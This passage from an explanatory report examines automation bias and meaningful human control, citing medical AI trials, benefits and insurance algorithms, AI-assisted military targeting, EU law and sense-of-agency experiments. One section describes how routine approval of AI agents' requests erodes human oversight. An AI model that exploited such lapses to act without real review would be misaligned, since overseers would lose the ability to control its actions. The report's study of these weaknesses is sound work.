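Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that exaggerated how suspicious an image was. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, also found that further training was strongly protective, though it included only about 20 residents.

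The experiment does not show how much the wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' accuracy. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not test them without AI, and they might have misread some images anyway. The experiment also differed from hospital practice, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in a system a hospital would use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. A separate simulation with 223 health professionals did compare accuracy with and without AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, participants were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

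Radiologists can also make mistakes when AI gives no warning. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean there was no cancer. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

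Automation bias may be largely the ordinary habit of deferring to advice. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. But automation adds scale, because one faulty program can give the same bad advice in every office that uses it.

### Physicians who knew about AI errors

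One possible remedy is to teach people that AI systems make mistakes. A randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the suggestions for three cases contained deliberate errors.

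Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed set.

These averages probably understate the effect on physicians who read a wrong suggestion. Only three of the six cases contained errors, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model. But the comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap may reflect the help that the other physicians missed rather than harm from the errors.

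The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But the participants had recently studied how to judge AI output and were free to ignore the suggestions, so relying on such a course as the only safeguard would be unwise.

### When checking is worth the time

It is tempting to treat every missed failure as carelessness. But checks take time, and a check is worthwhile only if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the machine fails, *d* the chance that a check catches a failure, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays if

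*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong award takes the people involved a total of 1,000 minutes to resolve through phone calls, appeals and repayments. A check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. Checking then saves time overall if more than one award in 400 is wrong (2 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.0025).

If the software gets one award in 100 wrong, each two-minute check saves eight minutes on average, so the caseworker should check every claim. In 1,000 claims she would meet ten errors, catch eight and miss two. If a better version gets one award in 1,000 wrong, a two-minute check saves less than a minute on average, so she should stop checking. The one error in those 1,000 claims will then get through, but the office is still better off because the average time lost to checks and errors falls from four minutes per claim to one.

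So when software improves, not checking can become the sensible choice. By the definition above, a caseworker who stops checking software that fails once in 1,000 cases is not complacent, because the failures do not justify the effort. But she will look negligent to anyone who later examines the one bad award.

The result changes if most of the lost time is someone else's. Suppose the caseworker loses only 50 of the 1,000 minutes, redoing the claim when it comes back, and the claimant loses the other 950. Each check still takes the caseworker two minutes.

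| Software's failure rate | Average minutes a check saves everyone | Average minutes it saves the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 400 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

Her own threshold is now one failure in 20. When the failure rate is between one in 400 and one in 20, checking is worth the effort overall, but the caseworker gains nothing from it. A manager who tells her to be more careful is asking her to give up her own time for the claimant's benefit, and may also be counting how many claims she closes. This is the main reply to the charge that complacency is mere carelessness. People may be responding sensibly when they skip checks that take up their own time to prevent errors that harm someone else.

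The review of medical education reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify, which is what one would expect if *c* rises. Skill affects *d*. If a caseworker is so out of practice that she catches only 20% of errors, the threshold rises from one failure in 400 to one in 100, so she also has less reason to check.

The hardest quantity for her to know is *p*. Software that fails once in 400 cases has about a 37% chance of getting 400 in a row right, so a long clean record is weak evidence of whether the true rate is above or below the threshold. And if she stops checking, she may never hear of the errors that would have corrected her estimate.

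There is also evidence that people check too little even by their own standards. In the 1993 flight simulation, people became worse at catching the failures of constant-reliability automation even when it missed many malfunctions. If they had been weighing the benefits of monitoring against the effort, they should have watched such poor automation closely. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation. The best strategy in the model was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty.

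That result can be consistent with the calculation above, because the same behaviour is best for any two failure rates on the same side of the threshold. Better reliability justifies checking less only if it brings the machine's failure rate below the threshold. Some lapses in monitoring are therefore reasonable under this calculation, while others are real mistakes.

### Keeping people involved

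Some remedies give people back part of the work. Intermediate automation, for example, leaves them part of each decision. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined this as a way to avoid out-of-the-loop problems. In that experiment, more automation tended to come with better awareness but also a heavier perceived workload. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without drawbacks. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would have serious consequences. An office that follows this advice gives up some of the speed and accuracy it bought the software for.

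*Adaptive* automation moves a task back and forth between person and machine, depending on the situation or on how the person is doing. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues studied such shifts, together with variations in reliability, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. The 1993 simulation offers indirect support for the idea, because people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. An office could get some of the same variety without making its software less reliable by giving caseworkers every twentieth claim to decide by hand. They would be slower on those claims and would make some errors that the software would have avoided. Frequent handovers can also leave a person momentarily unsure who is in charge.

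People can also form their own judgment before they see the machine's. This makes them work through the evidence, and people remember what they produced themselves better than what they read. It also gives them something to compare with the advice. In a diagnostic system that Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI assess each case independently, and the AI then synthesizes the two assessments. Sánchez also favours having clinicians form hypotheses before they consult the system, but presents the advantages of this order as a hypothesis.

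The drawback is that the person does the whole job every time. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to decide a claim unaided, *c* rises from two minutes to 20. Even if she then caught every error, this would be worth the time only if the software failed on more than one claim in 50. With more reliable software, it makes sense only for a sample of claims or for those where a mistake would do unusual damage.

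### Planted errors and warning signals

Organizations can also plant known errors in the work to see whether people catch them. Checkers then encounter errors more often, without the machine becoming less accurate. Suppose the software gets one award in 100 wrong, so that a check is worth only 0.4 minutes to the caseworker in the example above. The office now plants an error in one claim in 50 and requires a two-hour refresher session for each one she misses. Checking saves her another 1.9 minutes on average, which brings the total to 2.3, enough to justify the time a check takes. The office also learns what share of errors she catches, which it could otherwise only guess.

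The direct evidence for planted errors as a remedy is thin. The mammography experiment and the physicians' trial used them to measure how far people follow bad advice, and participants got no feedback on their performance during the study. Onnasch and colleagues note earlier findings that experiencing failures during training changes how people perform with automation, but none of their 18 experiments used such training. Planting errors also takes work, because someone has to invent realistic ones and make sure that none reaches a claimant. If the planted errors are too similar, caseworkers will learn to spot them and still miss real mistakes.

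Warning signals make checking more selective, which helps if errors cluster in recognisable cases. If software fails once in 1,000 claims overall but once in 50 for seasonal workers, the seasonal workers' claims are the ones to check. The strongest test of this idea is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI use. Each diagnosed six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families.

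Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both signals together, so it cannot show which helped. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and such errors may be easier for other models to flag than a mistake the models would all make. A green light on a shared mistake could do harm by giving physicians a reason to skip a check.

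After the mammography experiment, Dratsch similarly suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But the review of medical education reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Accountability shifts some of the loss from an error back to the person who could have caught it, so a caseworker who must answer for wrong awards has more reason to check them. It is fair to hold her responsible only if she has the time and authority to correct the errors she finds.

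## When a person is formally in charge but cannot change the outcome

Organisations often automate a decision but keep a person to approve it, and that person may have no practical way to decide differently. A benefits office might require a caseworker to sign every award while giving her thirty seconds for each, showing her only the final figure, or calling her in to explain any change. She has formal authority, but claimants get the same awards they would get without her.

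A person in this position lacks meaningful human control. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that humans should keep such control but did not agree on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions. *Tracking* requires the system, which includes the people as well as the machine, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

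### Tracking and tracing in one decision

Suppose a fruit picker earns €6,000 between June and August and nothing for the rest of the year. The benefits office pays an award to anyone who earns less than €15,000 a year. Its software multiplies the picker's last three months' wages by four and estimates a yearly income of €24,000. It recommends refusing the award, and the caseworker approves the refusal.

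The test for tracking is whether the result would change if the relevant facts did. The office should refuse someone who earns €6,000 every three months and give the fruit picker an award. It refuses both, so its decisions do not track the reason for the income limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate it with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It did well until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The office's software could likewise be right about nearly everyone with a steady job, so a good record does not prove that it tracks the reason for the limit.

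Tracing also fails when one person understands the system and another is responsible for the outcome. The programmer knows that the software multiplies by four, but assumes that caseworkers will correct the result for people with seasonal incomes. Meanwhile the caseworker, who knows she is responsible for the award, assumes that the software already allows for seasonal work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem in an army. Its programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, who overestimate what it can do.

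Neither condition requires a person to look at every case. If the official who bought the software understood the problem, accepted responsibility and had the program use twelve months of payslips, the office could meet both conditions for this kind of claim. The theory also does not specify whose reasons count. A ministry that mainly wants to spend less might be content with the refusals, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad aims.

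### What a reviewer needs

Most organisations rely on individual review, which corrects an error only if several conditions hold. The caseworker needs access to the evidence that the award is wrong, the competence to recognise what it means, and enough time to read and understand it. She also needs the authority to change the award. Even then, she has to be willing to use that authority, and she is unlikely to be if disagreeing with the software gets her into trouble.

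The caseworker needs all five of these to correct an error. If each is met in 80% of the cases where the software is wrong and the earlier needs are met, she corrects only about a third of the errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one is never met, she corrects none, so training staff well does not help them correct errors if they have no time to do it.

Organisations tend to assume that operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists both among common wrong assumptions. Reviewers may also miss a system's failures, because AI systems give few signs of when they are failing and reviewers can lose the skill to notice.

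### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what support they could apply for. About a third were assigned to the third profile, for which job centres offered very little help. The software calculated the profile from 24 questions, and the counsellor who conducted the interview could change the result.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports, using ministry figures, that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one, so they knew how and had the formal power to do so.

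The counsellors had little time, however. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. That December, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each required question. Changing a profile also took extra work and carried some risk. The counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes, which the ministry could inspect. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

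The low override rate is unlikely to mean that the software was usually right, because in an official evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) also found that counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it. They attribute this partly to government policy, how job centres were run, and ways of working around the software without openly correcting it.

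The override rate understates the counsellors' influence, because they also chose which answers to enter. They asked open questions and then picked the closest answer from a fixed list that the unemployed person could not see. For example, the 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors entered "too much competition" or "health restrictions" instead. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the software calculated.

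So counsellors could change some outcomes, but mostly by shaping the answers before the software produced a result. This was a poor substitute for the power to override, because it left no record of the counsellor's reasons, and an unemployed person whose answer the counsellor misread had no way to find out. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have set out in law which data the system used.

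### Doctors who sign insurance denials

In 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system used by the large American health insurer Cigna. An algorithm compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If the claim does not match the list, the algorithm sends it to a company doctor, who signs the denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

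Former Cigna employees said the company's doctors approved denials in batches without opening patients' files. One doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled, and one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months. If this account is right, the doctors lacked both the information and the time to use their medical skill.

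Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit state their positions. The company says it designed PxDx to speed up the approval of covered services. It also says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and could reverse the denial on appeal if they received evidence that the treatment was necessary.

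Speed alone does not prove that the denials were wrong. If a policy clearly excludes a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor who studies the file for twenty minutes may reach the same answer. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that the system cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. On this view, the reasons that matter are those in the coverage policy, and the process tracks them. The patients suing Cigna argue that the relevant reasons are medical, and that the company promised a doctor would assess each person's need.

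ProPublica describes a case in which Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, Cigna objected that he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and found that the test had been necessary. The case shows that a list can miss a good medical reason, but not how often that happens.

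No court has settled the matter. Courthouse News reported that in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed a claim for the benefits themselves but allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to go ahead. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, with a trial scheduled for November 2027.

### Targeting in the Iran war

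AI-assisted targeting in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raises the same problem with far more at stake. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

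US officials quoted in the press blamed the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

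These statements can all be true. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before, so we cannot tell from this figure how long anyone spent on a decision. If the intelligence was outdated, an officer who relied on the same files could have approved the strike carefully and still seen no sign that the building was a school. If warnings were ignored, the failure was different, because someone had the information but it did not reach or persuade the person with authority. Until investigators publish what the officers saw, how long they had and who could have stopped the strike, we can infer little about whether anyone had meaningful control from the fact that a human made the final decision.

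### Why people approve AI agents' requests by routine

People who use AI agents usually have full authority over them and no boss who punishes them for refusing a request, but their approvals can still become routine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) brings together research on how this "approval fatigue" develops.

One cause is that the same person is both user and supervisor. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program wants it fixed, but each request for permission holds up the work until they click "approve". The agent also produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. To judge a request properly, the user has to remember what the agent has already done and work out what the next step might break.

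Users therefore take shortcuts. In one study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually work, which makes them hard to give up. After a long run of harmless requests, people approve the next one quickly and out of habit, and they do not easily switch to careful thinking in the middle of a task.

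This position paper relies partly on older research about other kinds of automation and on developers' own accounts. It does not measure how often routine approvals let something harmful through. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, also warn that relying on agents can erode workers' oversight, but their evidence is even weaker. A language model wrote their 8,356 risk scenarios, and 45 workers rated a sample of them as plausible.

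The approval figures for Claude Code fit the explanation, because users rejected plans far more often than single actions. Plans come up less often and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may therefore preserve more of their control than asking them to approve every step, if the agent keeps to the plan.

### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the person who approved its output is easy to identify and can be blamed even if they had little control over what the system did. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her main examples is the crash of Air France 447,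 after which public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, although poor cockpit design and gaps in training had contributed.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a case in Detroit in which police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The companies that supplied the software and the police chief both blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the software. The department disciplined a detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

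Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. The term "moral crumple zone" applies only where the blame is out of proportion to the control. In the benefits office, it would apply if managers gave a caseworker thirty seconds to check an award and then disciplined her because it was wrong. This arrangement also gives managers a bad incentive, because keeping a reviewer who cannot change much costs little and gives them someone to blame.

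### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a document on how organisations should arrange human intervention, points out that they must still let the person obtain it when the exception rests on a contract or consent.

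The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having a clerk click "approve", although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The person overseeing the decision must have the competence and authority to change it, and must consider all the relevant information.

The EU Court of Justice closed another legal gap with its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number while the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost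 always refused consumer loans when the score was poor. Courts can therefore consider what determined the outcome, not only who formally made the decision.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

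Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

Of the five things a reviewer needs, these rules deal directly with information, competence and authority. Neither article sets a minimum review time or forbids employers to penalise staff who disagree with the software, although a court might read "support" to include both protections. In the Polish job centres, time and protection from penalties were the weakest of the five. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise such rules for listing what overseers must be able to do but rarely addressing whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

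### Green's case against oversight laws

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches, because people are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explaining the algorithm often does not help.

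Green's second argument is that these policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer complaints about errors by pointing to the staff who check it. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The court acknowledged doubts about the program's accuracy and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no point in showing judges a score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, in which case its quality matters a great deal.

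Green proposes that before using an algorithm, agencies show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to approve this justification. Green argues that if officials would not trust a system without a person to correct it, they should improve the system or abandon it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* makes a milder recommendation, calling for continuous checks on whether human control is effective.

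The argument about legitimising flawed systems is convincing where nobody has tested the oversight, as in the Polish system. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. He also leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. Much depends on what people know that isn't in the algorithm's data. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and finds that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past and to certain risk factors. That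 is at least the right kind of reason for an override, although it doesn't make the decision correct.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

The strongest objection to giving people more power over automated decisions is that they may use it badly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. New employees stayed about 15% longer after companies introduced the test. Managers who more often chose a lower-graded applicant over a higher-graded one hired employees who left sooner, even when their applicant pools were similar.

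If managers had mostly overruled the test because they noticed something it missed, their exceptions should have done better. The result suggests that they were often biased or mistaken. The companies did not randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test, so other differences between managers may have played a part. The study also mainly measured how long people stayed, and a manager might reasonably prefer someone who works well and leaves early. Still, the study is strong evidence against assuming that discretion improves decisions. Green reports a similar problem among American judges, who often override recommendations to release defendants before trial and tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

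Even a fairly good reviewer can increase the number of errors if the software is usually right. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A caseworker reviews them all, corrects 30 of the 50 errors and mistakenly changes 4% of the 950 correct decisions, which is 38. There are now 58 wrong decisions instead of 50. To reduce the total, she would have to wrongly change fewer than 30 of the 950, or about 3%. This gets harder as the software becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that she could wrongly change.

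The number of overrides is a poor measure of human control. Some guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are in effect automated. An office could satisfy that guidance by encouraging staff to make needless overrides. It would learn more by checking a sample of overrides to see how many were right.

### What human control is for

Whether this objection is decisive depends on the purpose of human control. If the aim is accuracy, organisations should keep human review only where it reduces errors. That would mean giving people the cases where they have information the software lacks, such as the fruit picker's, and automating the rest. In the hiring study, it might have meant giving managers less discretion.

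Accountability is a different aim, and a person can provide it without reviewing individual cases. It requires someone who understands the system, has to explain its results and can change it. In Detroit, that would have been the police chief more than the detective. In the benefits office, it would be the official who decides how the software estimates income, because correcting that formula would help every seasonal worker. Requiring a caseworker to sign each award adds little accountability if she cannot explain the figure or get the formula changed.

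Even when human involvement doesn't improve accuracy, legitimacy is the strongest reason for it. Green describes a widely held principle that public decisions should respond to a person's circumstances, and he cites research in which people found being judged by an algorithm dehumanising. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her situation to someone who can understand it, even if the office's error rate stays the same. But talking to an official satisfies that principle only if the official has the power to change the decision because of what she says.

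People disagree most about legitimacy when a decision can kill. Some critics of autonomous weapons object only that today's machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, a problem that better technology could eventually solve. Others, including the Holy See, hold that a machine should never control whether a human being lives or dies, however accurate it becomes. They would still want a person to decide on each strike even if that person made more mistakes than the machine, and they would have to accept the additional deaths.

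## How automation changes the feeling of being in control

People's sense of agency does not always match the control they have, but it still matters because people who feel they caused a result are more likely to feel responsible for it. Psychologists have therefore studied where the sense of agency comes from and how automation affects it.

### How the feeling arises

The best-known explanation is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the person will see, hear and feel as a result, then compares that prediction with what happens. If they match, the person feels that they caused the event, and if they don't, the feeling weakens. For example, a caseworker who types a figure expects to see it appear in the box, so her feeling of having caused the result weakens if the software instantly replaces her figure with its own.

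*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) describes experiments in which people who made a sound felt less like its source when they heard it after a delay.

People also infer from the context whether they caused something, and are more likely to think they did if they had the outcome in mind beforehand and no other cause stands out. In an experiment by Wegner and colleagues, each participant wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter standing behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, especially when they heard each movement announced in advance. The participants had not moved, so the feeling cannot have come from comparing their own movements with a prediction.

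*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) describes a theory that combines the two explanations: the brain gives more weight to whichever source of information is more reliable at the time. If people cannot tell exactly what their own movements contributed, they rely more on other cues, such as how well the task is going.

### Measuring the feeling in milliseconds

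The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, usually on a numerical scale. This captures their considered judgement, which may differ from what they felt while acting.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, found an effect that psychologists have since used to measure the feeling of control indirectly. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds. They pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. Afterwards they reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key or heard the tone. They also judged each event when it occurred alone. In another condition, magnetic stimulation of the brain made the participants' own hands twitch, and the same tone followed.

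| | Key press, then tone | Involuntary twitch, then tone |
|---|---|---|
| First event, when it occurred alone | Felt 6 ms late | Felt 83 ms late |
| First event, when the tone followed | Felt 21 ms late | Felt 56 ms late |
| Tone, when it occurred alone | Felt 15 ms late | Felt 15 ms late |
| Tone, after the first event | Felt 31 ms early | Felt 46 ms late |
| Change in the felt interval | 61 ms shorter | 58 ms longer |

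Based on how people judged each event alone, the key press and the tone should have seemed 259 ms apart (250 + 15 − 6). When the tone followed the key press, they seemed only 198 ms apart (250 − 31 − 21). Haggard and colleagues called this shortening *intentional binding*. After an involuntary twitch, the interval seemed longer. In many later experiments, people estimate the interval directly instead of using a clock, and researchers take shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

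### A flight task with four levels of automation

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures to study automation. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft that had to change course when another aircraft was in the way. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level the software chose the heading, and at the third it also set it. At the highest level the software did all three steps and the participant only watched. A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear.

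With each step up in automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and felt less strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre. The two measures were strongly negatively correlated within each person, with an average correlation of −0.84.

At the first three levels, the new heading took effect only when the participant pressed the button. Participants' feeling of control weakened anyway, because they had done less of the work leading up to the press. A caseworker could likewise feel less and less like the person who decides as software takes over reading and calculating, even if every payment still needs her approval.

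The experiment was small, with nine trials per person at each level. At the highest level of automation, participants pressed no button and timed the delay from a light and a sound, so that level is hard to compare with the others. Automation made no detectable difference when the message came after only 0.75 seconds. This is odd, because binding was strongest at the shortest delay in the 2002 experiments. Berberian and colleagues suggest that people link actions and results most strongly at whatever delay is normal for the task.

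### Does binding measure agency or causation?

Critics argue that binding shows only that people believe one event caused another, whether or not they were the cause. Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, lists studies that found similar shortening after forced actions, between other people's actions and their results, and between causally linked events that nobody's action had started. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* describes research on children aged 4 to 11 in which binding did not differ significantly between events started by the child and events started by a machine. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* adds that earlier studies of involuntary movement had flawed methods, and that any effect of intention is small.

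Tanaka tested an explanation that does not need a special sense of agency. People expect causes to have quick effects, so if they believe that the key press caused the tone, they combine the interval they sensed with the interval they expected. Suppose someone senses 250 ms, expects 100 ms and gives the expectation a weight of 40%. Their estimate is then

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 250 = 190 ms.

If people think two events are unrelated, they have no reason to adjust their estimate of the interval between them. If they expect a longer interval than the one they sensed, they give a longer estimate, so the same model can account for the involuntary twitches. Models of this type generally fitted the judgements of Tanaka's 76 participants better than the alternatives did.

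In support of the measure, some studies found that adults showed stronger binding for their own actions than for someone else's, though others found no such difference. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* casts doubt on the idea that binding comes from predicting one's own movements, but suggests that binding could still contribute to the sense of agency by making actions and results seem closer together. Feeling in control of an outcome also includes feeling that one caused it. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* accordingly interprets the flight experiment as evidence that automation weakened both the sense of agency and the perceived link between action and effect.

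The critics are right that binding alone cannot show that someone feels in control. The flight experiment's conclusion is better supported because ratings also fell, although participants were rating how much they had *caused* the manoeuvre. Experiments that ask directly about control avoid this problem, but their results are more mixed.

### Help that strengthens the feeling, and help that weakens it

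Ueda and colleagues asked 60 people to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target with a joystick. The computer reduced the distance between cursor and target by a fixed percentage without telling them. People felt more in control with 33% help than with none. With 80%, 85% or 90% help, they felt about as much in control as with none. They felt less in control than with no help only at 95% and 100%, although they thought their performance was better than ever.

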